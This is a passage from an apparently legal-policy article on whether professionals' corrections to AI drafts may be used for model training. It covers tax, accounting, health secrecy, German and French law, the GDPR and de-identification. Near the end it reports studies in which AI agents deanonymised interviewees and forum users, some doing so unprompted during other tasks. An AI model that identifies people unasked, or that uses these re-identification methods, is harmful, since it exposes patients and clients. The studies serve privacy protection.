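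The IRS office that disciplines tax practitioners issued guidelines on AI in June 2026. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Professional Responsibility in the Age of Generative AI* quotes its warning that a program may reuse one client's data to answer a question about another. The office told practitioners to use only secure, "enterprise-approved" AI. This is sensible advice for choosing a tool, but using a business account does not mean the taxpayer has consented to training.

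### Accountants' codes

Much of an accountant's work, such as auditing, falls outside section 7216 and is governed by professional codes instead. The code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) forbids members in public practice to disclose confidential client information without specific consent. But an accountant may share information with an outside provider without that consent if the accountant has told the client that the firm may use one, a contract binds the provider to confidentiality, and the accountant has reasonable assurance about the provider's safeguards. In the 2008 rulemaking, a commenter asked the Treasury to adopt the AICPA's approach for tax returns. The Treasury declined because that approach would have let preparers give return information to any provider without the client's consent.

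When a provider is hired to help with drafting, its own training is not part of that help. The AICPA's code also requires accountants to get a client's specific consent before using confidential client information for their own purposes, such as publishing benchmarks, even when readers will not learn which client it came from. Training a general product is much closer to such use than to hosting a firm's software.

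The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, whose code many national bodies adopt, revised it for new technology in 2023. The revised code forbids accountants to use confidential information without authority to benefit themselves, their firm or a third party. The revisions have no separate rule on training AI, but their guidance on asking clients for permission lists technology development as an example of a purpose to disclose to the client. An accounting firm that trains even a private model on client files therefore has more to justify than an American law firm, which may generally use what it learned from one client to serve the next.

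### Therapy notes and addiction records

HIPAA gives *psychotherapy notes*, a mental health professional's notes on what was said in a counselling session, more protection than the rest of a patient's record if they are kept separate from it. A hospital needs the patient's authorisation for almost any use of them, so it cannot train a model on them as quality improvement. The professional who wrote them may use them for treatment, and a clinic may use them to teach trainees counselling, but training a language model fits the teaching exception no better than it fits HIPAA's general allowance for training students. The authorisation rule also overrides HIPAA's other privacy provisions. Read literally, that includes the permission to de-identify records, so a vendor would need the patient's authorisation even to de-identify the notes for its own purposes.

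Most corrections by therapists will not get this protection. An AI scribe usually drafts a progress note for the main record, and HIPAA's definition of psychotherapy notes excludes anything kept there. It also excludes summaries of diagnosis, symptoms and progress, wherever the therapist keeps them. A therapist who changes "patient reports low mood" to "patient describes grief after a miscarriage" may be editing an ordinary medical record, even if the conversation was intimate.

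Records from federally assisted addiction treatment programmes have their own regulations, known as Part 2. These regulations protect even the fact that someone is a patient, because people may avoid treatment if they fear prosecution or losing their job. Under changes made in 2024, a patient can give one written consent for all future treatment, payment and health care operations. Separately kept counselling notes need their own consent.

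Part 2 lets a programme share records without consent with a *qualified service organisation*, a contractor that agrees in writing to follow the same rules. The contractor may receive only what it needs to serve the programme. A vendor could train a model for the programme under such an agreement, but training its general product is not a service to the programme. A patient's general consent to the use of records for healthcare operations would not clearly cover that training. De-identification is easier than for psychotherapy notes, because Part 2 protects only records that would identify someone as a patient.

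### Germany

Section 203 of the German Criminal Code makes it an offence for doctors, lawyers, tax advisers and members of several other professions to reveal without authority a secret they learned in their work. It protects business secrets as well as personal ones, so it would cover Ms R.'s diagnosis and the seal failures in Rotterdam. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or two if the offender acts for payment or to enrich someone.

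Since a reform in 2017, the section has let professionals disclose secrets to outside people who contribute to their work, as far as using their services requires it. If those people pass the secrets on, they commit an offence themselves, and a professional who failed to bind them to secrecy can also be punished.

Section 43e of the Federal Lawyers' Act applies the same test to lawyers and adds conditions. The lawyer must choose the provider carefully and sign a contract that warns the provider of the criminal penalties and limits it to the secrets it needs for the job. If the provider works abroad, the protection there must generally be comparable to Germany's. The lawyer also needs the client's consent for a service that directly serves a single matter, such as translating the evidence in one case.

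A drafting tool has to read the indemnity to improve it, so disclosing the indemnity to the tool passes the test. Disclosing it to train the provider's next model fails, because the lawyer can use the tool just as well with training off. If a provider doesn't offer a version without training, the careful choice is another provider. Training a model solely for the firm is easier to defend, since the training is the service the firm has bought.

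Section 204 goes further and sets a penalty of up to two years in prison for a professional who exploits a client's secret without authority. Lawyers usually take exploitation to mean profiting from the secret's economic value. A provider that learned from the Tarnbrook edit how to limit an indemnity would be profiting mainly from the lawyer's skill. A charge of exploitation would be much more plausible if the provider trained on a client's unpublished manufacturing process to produce a better engineering model.

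The person a secret belongs to can consent to its disclosure. This is simple for Tarnbrook's own affairs, but German lawyers disagree about who can consent when a client has passed on somebody else's secret.

### France

Under Article 226-13 of the French Criminal Code, anyone who reveals secret information entrusted to them through their profession faces up to a year in prison and a €15,000 fine. Because the offence is revealing the secret, a firm that trained a model on its own computers would commit it only if the secret got out.

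Unlike Germany's section 203, the French article has no clause for outside providers. French lawyers' professional rules partly fill this gap by making lawyers responsible for ensuring that their staff and everyone who works with them keep the secret. These rules imply that lawyers may have helpers, and a provider that only drafts can claim to be one. A provider that trains AI for its own benefit is doing more than helping the lawyer. It has no statutory exception to rely on, so its position is weaker than in Germany.

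The client's consent would solve the problem in Germany, but it may not in France. The French lawyers' national rules describe professional secrecy as a matter of public order, "general, absolute and unlimited in time", and the traditional view is that a client cannot release a lawyer from it. France's highest court likewise held in 1947 that nobody could free doctors from their duty of secrecy.

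Critics think secrecy exists for the client's benefit, so the client should be able to waive it. They can point out that clients are not bound by it and may publish their lawyer's letters themselves. Defenders answer that if clients could release their lawyers from secrecy, then police, insurers and employers would press them to do so and draw conclusions from a refusal. This argument is good where someone wants to know what a particular client said. It is weaker for AI training, where a provider wants thousands of edits and does not care whether any one client refuses, although a discount for clients who agree would be a mild form of the same pressure.

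On the strict view, Tarnbrook's consent would not protect a French lawyer who sent the full correction to a provider for training. Tarnbrook could still send its own copy. Patients have less freedom, because the French Public Health Code forbids selling identifiable health data even if the patient agrees.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | What it restricts | Who can consent | Maximum penalty |
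|---|---|---|---|
| US tax returns (section 7216) | Disclosure and use, even of anonymous data | The taxpayer, in writing and beforehand | One year in prison, a $1,000 fine, or both |
| AICPA code | Disclosure, and the accountant's own use where it may lead to disclosure | The client | Professional discipline |
| International accountants' code | Disclosure, and use for the advantage of the accountant, the firm or others | The client | Professional discipline under national rules |
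| US psychotherapy notes (HIPAA) | Disclosure and almost all use | The patient, by a specific authorisation | Ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine, if for commercial advantage |
| US addiction records (Part 2) | Disclosure and use | The patient, in writing | The same as under HIPAA |
| Germany (sections 203 and 204) | Disclosure, and exploiting the secret | The person whose secret it is | One year in prison or a fine; two years if for gain or by exploitation |
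| France (article 226-13) | Disclosure | Disputed: the client, or nobody | One year in prison and a €15,000 fine |

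## Data-protection law

Tarnbrook's lawyer and Ms R.'s doctor owe secrecy because of their professions. An AI provider may owe secrecy only by contract, but in Europe it must also follow data-protection law whenever a trace concerns an identifiable living person. The main statute is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The UK kept a close copy after leaving the EU. Both laws place most duties on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, rather than on the *processor*, which handles the data on the controller's instructions.

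### Whose data a correction is

Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The best guide to how this definition applies to corrections is *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), in which the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered an examiner's comments on an exam script. Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an open-book finance exam four times. He asked the institute that set it for all the personal data it held about him, and it sent him 17 documents but not his marked script. The institute said the script was not personal data, and the Irish data protection commissioner agreed.

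The court disagreed, holding that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. The examiner's comments expressed an opinion of Nowak's knowledge, were meant to evaluate him, and could affect whether he entered the profession. They also related to the examiner, because the same information can be personal data about several people.

A doctor's correction of an AI's draft relates to Ms R. even though the doctor is assessing software rather than her. Its content describes her illness, and its effect is to change her treatment. The correction also relates to the doctor because it records the doctor's professional judgement. If a senior lawyer corrects a clause that a junior drafted with AI, the comment also relates to the junior, much as the examiner's comments related to Nowak.

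| Part of the record | Whose personal data it is |
|---|---|
| Ms R.'s age, job, town, diagnosis and wedding | Ms R.'s |
| The doctor's change of antibiotic | Ms R.'s and the doctor's |
| The lawyer's advice never to leave an indemnity uncapped | The lawyer's |
| The £2 million cap and the seal failures in Rotterdam | Usually nobody's, because Tarnbrook is a company |

The GDPR therefore does not protect Tarnbrook's most damaging secret unless the text also identifies a person, such as the engineer who designed the seals. It gives more protection to the lawyer who wrote the comment than to the client whose secret the comment reveals.

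The CJEU also accepted that a candidate has a legitimate interest in objecting to the use of answers and comments outside the exam procedure, especially if the institute sends them to third parties without permission. Sending a correction to a provider for training is similar. But candidates cannot use their right to rectify inaccurate data to fix wrong answers, since the errors show what they knew at the time. Ms R. would likewise probably fail if she asked a provider to correct the AI's draft in a preference pair, because the draft, though wrong about her illness, accurately records what the AI wrote.

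### A legal basis for training

A controller needs one of the six legal grounds in article 6 for everything it does with personal data. For training a commercial model, the realistic grounds are consent and legitimate interests. A public hospital cannot rely on legitimate interests for its official tasks and would usually have to show that the training is necessary for a task in the public interest.

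The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, explained how legitimate interests apply to AI in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). To rely on legitimate interests, the controller must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not override it.

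Building a better drafting assistant is a legitimate interest, but it is harder to show that training on real edits is necessary. The EDPB asks whether a less intrusive method would achieve the same aim, and training on invented disputes, as Harvey did, is an obvious candidate. Even if a provider has good reason to prefer real edits, it rarely needs the names and dates in them. The EDPB's opinion suggests replacing real names with fake ones when the substance of the data does not matter for the training.

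Whether the provider's interest outweighs other people's depends heavily on what those people would reasonably expect. The EDPB distinguishes between using someone's data to tailor a service to that person and using it to improve the service for every customer. It also considers whether the person has a direct link with the controller. A lawyer who uses a drafting tool has at least some link with the provider and can read its terms. Ms R. has no such link and may not know that the tool exists.

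The opinion lists measures that could tip the balance in the provider's favour. They include an unconditional opt-out and a delay between collecting the records and training on them, which gives people time to object. Both would work reasonably well for lawyers' own data but would do little for patients unless the hospital told them about the training.

Consent avoids this weighing, but it must be specific, informed and freely given. A junior lawyer may feel unable to refuse, so a law firm would be unwise to rely on its employees' consent.

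### Training as a new purpose

Under the GDPR, a controller that collected personal data for one purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. Unless the person has consented to the new purpose or a law provides for it, the controller must assess compatibility under article 6(4) by considering the link between the purposes, its relationship with the person, the nature of the data, the possible consequences and any safeguards.

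When a hospital trains a model to fix errors in its own discharge notes, its purpose is fairly close to the one for which its doctors write them. A vendor that uses the notes to build a general product has a purpose much further from the original. Ms R. disclosed her illness in confidence to get treatment, and the vendor would use that information to sell software to other hospitals. Good safeguards reduce the danger to her, but they do not bring the vendor's purpose closer to treatment.

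The vendor might argue that training is research or statistics, which the GDPR treats as compatible with the original purpose if suitable safeguards are in place. The GDPR's preamble, however, describes the results of statistical processing as aggregate data that are not used for decisions about a particular person. A model that can repeat a patient's record does not fit that description. One that drafts discharge notes may not fit it either, because doctors use its output in treating particular patients. Genuine research into how models learn from corrections has a better claim to compatibility than product development does.

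Opinion 28/2024 does not cover purpose compatibility or the special rules on health data, so it does not give vendors general approval to train AI on medical corrections.

### Health data and professional secrecy

Article 9 forbids processing health data unless one of its exceptions applies. The processing also needs a ground under article 6. The simplest exception is the patient's explicit consent. Others, which generally depend on EU or national law, cover health care, public health, research, and the management of health services. A hospital that trains a model on its own corrections would probably argue that it is managing its services.

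Under article 9(3), a controller relying on the exception for care and management may have the data processed only by a professional bound by secrecy, under such a professional's responsibility, or by someone else with a duty of secrecy. The duty must come from EU or national law or from rules set by national bodies, so an ordinary confidentiality clause in a vendor's contract is probably not enough. Germany's section 203 imposes such a duty on a hospital's outside helpers, but it does not let the hospital disclose records to train a vendor's general product.

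Meeting article 9(3) also does not show that the training counts as care or management, because the paragraph only restricts who may handle the data for those purposes.

Law firms also have health data, for example in injury claims. Article 9 lets them use it to bring or defend legal claims, but a provider that trains on their edits is doing neither. The EDPB cites a 2023 judgment against Meta, in which the Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time, Article 9's ban on using such data covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. A single medical report could therefore make it unlawful to collect a large batch of otherwise ordinary edits.

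A controller that obtains someone's data from a third party must normally tell that person, unless the data must stay confidential under a duty of professional secrecy. This is why a lawyer does not have to notify everyone named in a client's file. A provider that used this exception to avoid telling people about its training set would be conceding that the records are secret, and would have to justify training on them.

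### When a vendor reuses records for itself

An AI vendor usually starts as the hospital's processor, and Article 28 requires it to follow the hospital's documented instructions. If the vendor chooses its own purpose for using the records, it counts as a controller for that use. It then needs its own legal basis and its own exception for health data, and must normally inform the patients. The hospital also needs grounds for sharing the records with the vendor.

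The French data-protection regulator, the CNIL, published guidance on this kind of reuse in 2022. A processor needs its customer's written authorisation, and the customer must first check that the specific new purpose is compatible with the original one. A general permission in standard terms to "improve our services" would not meet that requirement.

The feedback button is hard to reconcile with these rules. If a doctor clicks thumbs-down and the provider stores the whole conversation for training, the provider is probably acting as a controller. The doctor is giving an opinion of a draft, which hardly amounts to a considered decision by the hospital to let the provider reuse Ms R.'s record.

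### Coded records after *EDPS v SRB*

Providers often say that they receive only pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names and someone keeps the key. The CJEU case *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P, 2025) mainly concerned whether such data is personal for the recipient.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU agency that deals with failing banks. After the resolution of Banco Popular Español in 2017, it had to decide whether the bank's former shareholders and creditors deserved compensation. It invited their comments, replaced the names with codes, and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Only the SRB could match the codes to the names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte would receive their comments. A lower court annulled that decision, but the Court of Justice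 set the lower court's judgment aside on 4 September 2025 (CJEU, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept*, 2025).

The court held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it, so nobody needs to examine the opinion's purpose or effect to establish that link. This strengthens the claim that a lawyer's comment on a draft is the lawyer's personal data.

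The EU Court of Justice rejected the view that pseudonymised data is personal data for everyone. Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data* explains that its status depends on the circumstances, such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*, calls this a relative approach to data-protection law. Lewis Silkin's *It's nothing personal* suggests that some of AI developers' pseudonymised training data may now fall outside the GDPR.

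That is right, but the judgment gives providers limited help, because the organisation that sends them data still has its own duties. The SRB still had the key, so the comments were personal data for the SRB. The court assessed the duty to inform from the position of the organisation collecting the data, at the time of collection. The SRB therefore had to tell people about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone. A hospital that plans to send coded corrections to a provider must likewise tell its patients, and it needs a legal basis for sending the corrections.

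Whether the provider can identify a patient from coded corrections depends on what other records it can consult. Deloitte had no access to the SRB's list of names, but the maker of an AI scribe may hold the recording in which the doctor greets Ms R. by name, or the log of the original prompt. If its staff can match a coded correction to either, the code gives her very little protection. A separate company that receives only the corrections, cannot obtain the key and has promised not to look for the patients is much closer to Deloitte's position. Even then, the text itself must not identify her, and a swimming teacher from Ardvale with porphyria remains identifiable whatever code the hospital gives her.

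### Enforcement over doctors' records

The CNIL fined Cegedim Santé €800,000 in September 2024 in a case that closely resembles the reuse of corrections. Cegedim Santé sells software that doctors use for appointments, patient files and prescriptions. About 25,000 practices and 500 health centres in France used it. The company invited some of the doctors to join an "observatory", which collected data from their patients' files, and passed the data to customers for studies and statistics.

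The records had no names, but they included year of birth, sex, diagnoses, prescriptions and test results. Each patient of a given doctor also had a unique code, so anyone with the data could follow that patient's care over time. The CNIL concluded that the data was pseudonymised, not anonymous, because re-identification was technically possible. French law generally requires such a database to have the CNIL's authorisation or to comply with one of its published standards, and Cegedim Santé's database met neither condition.

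The CNIL also found that the software automatically copied patients' reimbursement histories when doctors looked them up in a state insurance service. Doctors were entitled to consult the histories, but that did not make the copying lawful. The same reasoning could apply to an AI tool that reads a whole file to draft one note and then keeps everything it read.

The decision came a year before *EDPS v SRB*, so a vendor could now argue that the regulator should consider whether the vendor itself can reasonably identify the patients, not whether it is technically possible for someone to do so. That argument would be good for a customer that bought only a few fields, but it is weaker for a company that supplies the doctors' software and receives detailed histories linked by a code.

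Italy's regulator had reached a similar conclusion in 2023, when it fined the company Thin €15,000 over an add-on to family doctors' software. The add-on replaced patients' identities with codes, which the regulator did not accept as anonymisation. In 2017, the British regulator found that the Royal Free hospital trust had broken data-protection law in the way it gave patients' records to DeepMind, but did not fine it. The French and Italian decisions were against the companies that collected the data, and the British one was against the hospital trust, so a vendor and its customer should both expect to be held responsible for a training scheme.

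### When a trained model is anonymous

If a model contains no personal data, the GDPR does not restrict its operation merely because it was trained on personal data. The EDPB disagrees with the common argument by providers that a model holds only numbers. It says that information can relate to a person even when encoded, and that a model's parameters may retain personal data that someone can later extract.

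Under the opinion's test, a model is anonymous only if two risks are insignificant for every person in the training data. One is that somebody extracts that person's data directly from the model, including by statistical inference. The other is that somebody obtains it through queries, intentionally or not. Regulators must consider all the means reasonably likely to be used by the controller or anyone else, including people who were not meant to have access.

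This test is strict because a model fails it by memorising even one patient's data, however well it protects everyone else's. The EDPB accepts that regulators may require less testing for a model that only a company's employees can use than for one that is open to the public. The case is therefore easier to make for a hospital's private model than for one whose weights anyone can download.

The controller has to supply the evidence. Regulators will look at how it selected and filtered the training data and whether it used methods such as *differential privacy*, which puts a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the model. They will also look at how it tested the model against known attacks such as *membership inference*, which tries to establish whether a particular record was in the training data. Passing these tests is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested.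 Filters on a model's output can make leaks through queries less likely, but they don't stop someone who has the weights from extracting data directly.

A provider that trains on corrections needs records that let the regulator confirm that its data-protection measures were effective. Without them, the regulator may find that the provider has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if its model is harmless.

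### If the training was unlawful

Regulators can fine a provider that had no legal basis for its training, restrict its use of the data, or order it to delete the records. The EDPB says they may even order it to delete the entire dataset or the model itself, if that is proportionate. They should consider the danger to people, the seriousness of the breach, the amount of data, and what is technically and financially feasible, including whether the provider could retrain the model. One unlawful correction among a million would rarely justify deleting the model, but such an order is much more likely if the provider built the model mainly on patients' records without a legal basis.

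The consequences of unlawful training depend largely on whether the model still holds personal data. If it does, running the model may also be unlawful because of the training. The EDPB expects any other organisation that runs the model, such as a hospital that has bought it, to have checked where the data came from and whether a regulator or court had found a breach. The check should be more thorough when the risks are greater, so a hospital should ask more about a medical model than about a tool that formats invoices.

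The opinion says the earlier breach should not affect the model's later operation if the provider can show that the model is anonymous. This follows from how the GDPR defines its scope, but it is unsatisfying for patients. A provider could train on Ms R.'s note unlawfully, keep the benefit of the doctor's correction and go on selling the model, as long as nothing about her remained in it. Fines for the training itself are then the main deterrent.

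### Withdrawing consent after training

A person can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful, so a training run that finished while Ms R.'s consent was valid remains lawful. If she withdraws consent, the provider must stop using her record and delete it without undue delay, unless there is another legal ground for keeping it. The deletion should include copies in preference pairs and practice environments. A scoring rule about porphyria and sulfonamides can stay, because it contains nothing about her.

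The provider can keep running the model if it is anonymous. If the model still holds her data, storing or running it counts as processing that data, and her consent no longer provides a basis. Legitimate interests would not be enough, since health data also needs an exception under article 9. The provider would have to remove her data from the model by retraining without the record, or perhaps by *unlearning*, a technique meant to undo a record's influence without retraining from scratch.

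Coding the records creates a practical problem, because someone must still be able to find Ms R.'s record to delete it. Destroying the key protects her better against identification but may leave her unable to withdraw. The safest order is to obtain consent, wait long enough for people to change their minds, and then train. The EDPB recommends a similar delay when processing relies on legitimate interests.

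### The Digital Omnibus in December 2026

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed several changes to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. It wanted to narrow the definition of personal data and add an Article 88c confirming that developers can rely on legitimate interests to build and operate AI. The Council of the EU asked the member states' delegations for their views on that article and on a new exception for sensitive data.

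The member states then changed their position more than once. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that they explicitly opposed article 88c in their compromise text of 15 April 2026. By June, much of what remained of the reform had moved into non-binding recitals and guidance from the EDPB, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). But the position that the Council of the EU announced on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026) restored the AI provision. White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that this position keeps the existing definition of personal data, adds standards for pseudonymisation and clarifies the legal ground for AI training.

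Privacy campaigners object to the new version, now called article 88bis. In noyb's *AI*, Max Schrems calls it "digital expropriation", and the group argues that companies' interests would automatically override people's rights. It also points out that the article's safeguards, such as the right to object, already apply. Even if companies' interests did automatically prevail, article 88bis would settle only the legal basis. A provider would still need an exception for health data, and professional secrecy would still bind the doctor.

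The proposed exception for sensitive data would not help much with doctors' corrections either, because a company that collects them to train a medical model wants the health data they contain. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes the Commission's version as covering sensitive data that a developer never wanted but cannot fully avoid.

None of this is law yet. Negotiations between the institutions cannot begin until the European Parliament agrees its own position, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 privacy amendments, according to noyb's *Ranking*. On 7 December 2026, Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus* reported that Parliament had paused its talks because of divisions within the EPP, its largest group.

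Guidance on anonymisation has also been slow. When the EDPB adopted its opinion on AI models in December 2024, its new guidelines on the subject were still planned, and it referred regulators to advice from 2014. Under that advice, a dataset may be anonymous if nobody can single out a person, link records about them or infer information about them. A provider that wants to rely on anonymity should at least be able to meet that standard.

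### Applying the GDPR to the two corrections

In the indemnity example, the GDPR mainly requires the provider to handle the lawyer's own data properly. The provider could probably rely on legitimate interests if it removed the lawyer's name and account details, explained the training and offered an easy opt-out. It would also have to remove anything about individuals at Tarnbrook or Corvane. The GDPR would then allow it to train on the sentence about Rotterdam, although the lawyer's duty of confidentiality would still forbid sharing that sentence without Tarnbrook's consent. The GDPR gives Mr Hale, the piano tuner, more protection than Tarnbrook because his tax affairs are his personal data.

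The discharge note must meet much stricter legal requirements. A hospital that trains its own model on it must find a suitable exception in national law and have people bound by secrecy supervise the work. A vendor that trains its general product on a note from which Ms R. can be identified should get her explicit consent, since its other legal arguments are weak.

If the hospital removes Ms R.'s age, job, town, dates and wedding and sends the rest under a code, the note may fall outside the GDPR for a recipient that cannot trace her. *EDPS v SRB* does not bind British courts, but the UK regulator also considers whether the particular recipient can identify the person. The hospital would still have to tell Ms R. who will receive the note, and she may not have known before then that a doctor's correction of her record is valuable to a software company.

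## Whether a correction can be made anonymous

Once Ms R.'s discharge note no longer identifies anyone, HIPAA lets a vendor sell it, the GDPR stops applying, and sharing it is not a breach of confidence under *Source Informatics*. Lawyers may similarly discuss a client's problem as a hypothetical. These permissions all depend on being able to remove whatever identifies the patient or client from a correction and still leave something worth learning.

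### De-identified, pseudonymised and anonymous

Data is *anonymous* if nobody can identify the person it describes by any means they are reasonably likely to use, including combining it with other information. *De-identification* means removing or changing the details that point to a person, and it may not make the data anonymous. *Pseudonymised data* is not anonymous, because it replaces those details with codes that someone can still reverse.

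"De-identified" has different legal meanings in the United States and Europe. In the United States, a record that meets HIPAA's standard for de-identification is no longer protected health information. In the UK and the EU, according to *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* (Ford, Pillinger and colleagues, 2025), de-identified data is legally the same as pseudonymised data and remains personal data, although since *EDPS v SRB* its status as personal data can depend on who holds it. The same de-identified note can therefore fall outside HIPAA and still be subject to the GDPR.

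### HIPAA's two methods

HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* explains the two ways to meet the American standard. Under the *safe harbour* method, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier:

- names
- places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover
- dates more exact than the year, and ages over 89
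- phone and fax numbers, and email, web and IP addresses
- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers
- vehicle and device identifiers
- fingerprints and other biometric data, and full-face photographs
- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code

The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify the patient, alone or in combination with other information.

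The other method is *expert determination*, in which someone with statistical expertise determines that the risk of a recipient identifying a patient is very small and documents the analysis. This method accounts for combinations of facts, but it is slow. In *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations*, Weatherhead, Hasan and colleagues (2026) say they know of no published way to apply it to each prompt in a conversation with an AI. A vendor that collects thousands of corrections a day would need an expert to approve the whole process in advance.

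Safe harbour removes Ms R.'s initial, the town of Ardvale and the date 3 March from the discharge note. The note still describes a 34-year-old swimming teacher who had an attack of acute intermittent porphyria after fasting before her wedding, because safe harbour's list of identifiers doesn't include jobs, diagnoses or weddings. A careful hospital would remove more, and the last item on the list may require it to. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) warns that a named specialist hospital, a rare diagnosis and a date of treatment can together identify a child with cancer. But software that looks for names and numbers would find nothing more to remove from Ms R.'s note.

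### Counting the people who match

*K-anonymity* measures a risk that safe harbour misses, which comes from *quasi-identifiers*. These are facts such as age or region that identify nobody alone but may do so together. A dataset is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifiers in it appears in at least *k* records. In this invented example, Ms R. is the third patient.

| Patient | Age band | Region | Diagnosis | Records with the same age band and region | Records with the same diagnosis too |
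|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30–39 | North | Urinary infection | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 30–39 | North | Urinary infection | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 30–39 | North | Acute intermittent porphyria | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 40–49 | South | Asthma | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 40–49 | South | Asthma | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 40–49 | South | Asthma | 3 | 3 |

If only age and region count as quasi-identifiers, *k* is 3. If diagnosis counts too, *k* falls to 1, because *k* is the size of the smallest group in the table. Even a high *k* doesn't prevent every disclosure. Anyone who knows that a neighbour in her forties is among the southern patients can learn that she has asthma without knowing which record is hers, because all the matching records list asthma.

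Ms R. is unique in this table, but people outside it might match her description. Suppose her disease causes symptoms in five people per million and the region has two million residents, so about ten of them have symptoms. If half of those are women, and one in six of the women is in her thirties, the expected number of other matches is below one, so she may well be the only match. Safe harbour would also let the hospital keep her exact age, which would make it very likely that she is the only match.

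A reader still has to connect the description with a name. Sometimes this is easy, as with a record whose town is "Ottawa" and whose profession is "Mayor", an example from *Evaluating Common De-Identification Heuristics for Personal Health Information*. Patients with rare diseases are at particular risk because many of them describe their diagnosis and treatment in open support forums. *Participation in patient support forums may put rare disease patient data at risk* warns that a reader can match those stories to a medical record.

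### When the unusual fact is the lesson

Corrections are harder to anonymise than ordinary records. An AI trained on many ordinary cases will usually draft an ordinary discharge note well enough, so the corrections that teach it most tend to come from unusual patients. Ms R.'s correction is typical, because her porphyria is both the reason for the edit and the fact most likely to identify her.

Weatherhead and colleagues measured how quickly such facts single out a patient. They simulated doctors describing 5,000 synthetic patients to a chatbot, one fact at a time, and counted how many of 133,262 synthetic records still matched. The facts included age band, sex, main diagnosis and main medication, but no listed identifier. By the end, 79.9% of the patients matched fewer than five records and 64.6% matched only their own. Doctors who began with age and sex typically got below five records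 after seven facts, but those who began with the rarest facts needed only four, and a correction like Ms R.'s gives the rarest fact first.

The simulation suggests that a vendor should assess everything it keeps about a patient together, because three edits to one note may each seem harmless when a filter checks them separately but help identify the patient when combined. It doesn't show that anyone could name these patients, since an attacker would also need the conversation and a database to search.

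Many corrections can be made anonymous. A doctor who shortens a sentence or moves the medication list to the top is teaching something that applies to every patient, so the vendor can remove nearly everything else without losing the lesson.

### Deals without names

There is no equivalent of HIPAA's list of identifiers for companies. The lawyer's test is whether a reader could work out who the client is or what situation is involved, so masking the names "Tarnbrook Pumps" and "Corvane Chemicals" is not enough on its own.

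Suppose that Tarnbrook's lawyer had also excluded from the indemnity any loss caused by seals fitted before a certain date. This exclusion would be the most instructive part of the edit, because it teaches a model to exclude a known defect, but it would also be the easiest part to recognise. Any other customer offered the same exclusion would know the supplier, and would learn that the problem went beyond its own contract. A larger deal may be recognisable from its price, industry and closing date, which companies often announce. The people best able to recognise a contract, such as competitors and the other side's lawyers, also have the most to gain from doing so.

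The lawyer could replace the date and the type of seal with "defects known to the supplier at signing" and keep most of the lesson, because the rule is general. An edit that depended on an odd feature of Tarnbrook's ownership might teach little if the lawyer described that feature so loosely.

### Agents that search the web

Researchers have measured the danger to people much more thoroughly than the danger to companies. Several of them used the same 1,250 interviews, which Anthropic published in December 2025 with some details redacted. In the interviews, an AI asked professionals how they use AI at work. They resemble the comments in work traces because professionals describe their work in their own words.

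In the newest experiment, Wen and Li (*AgentDoxx*, 2026) had AI agents read all 1,250 transcripts, search the web and try to name each speaker. They accepted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs, which left 43 people, or 3.4%. Nobody could confirm these matches, because Anthropic has not published the names. In a first pass, three transcripts led to a particular business or organisation instead of a person.

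To be able to check the models' answers, Wen and Li wrote 822 synthetic interviews based on real people who had identified themselves on Reddit. The five best set-ups named the right person in 47–48% of interviews. Three models with downloadable weights did so in 15–28% without searching the web, so cutting off internet access would not make such text safe. The models' stated confidence was also a fairly good guide to accuracy. When the six strongest set-ups reported high confidence, 89–97% of their answers were correct.

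Wen and Li used Presidio, Microsoft's redaction tool, to mask names and similar details in 143 interviews whose speakers had already been identified by at least one model. After masking, at least one model still identified the speaker in 85.3% of them. Most of the clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a job described alongside a project and a period of years. Replacing true details with false ones worked better, but some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors.

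*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (March 2026) similarly reported that agents outperformed the classic statistical method at identifying people from sparse film ratings published by Netflix, recovering 79.2% of identities compared with 56.0%. The agents also identified people without being asked to while doing other tasks, so a provider's own agent might name a patient while sorting corrections.

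Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each user's posts, removed the names and links, and gave the summary to an AI agent. The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 users, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. In a larger matching test without web search, a language model linked 45.1% of accounts at 99% precision, and an adaptation of the older method linked 0.1%.

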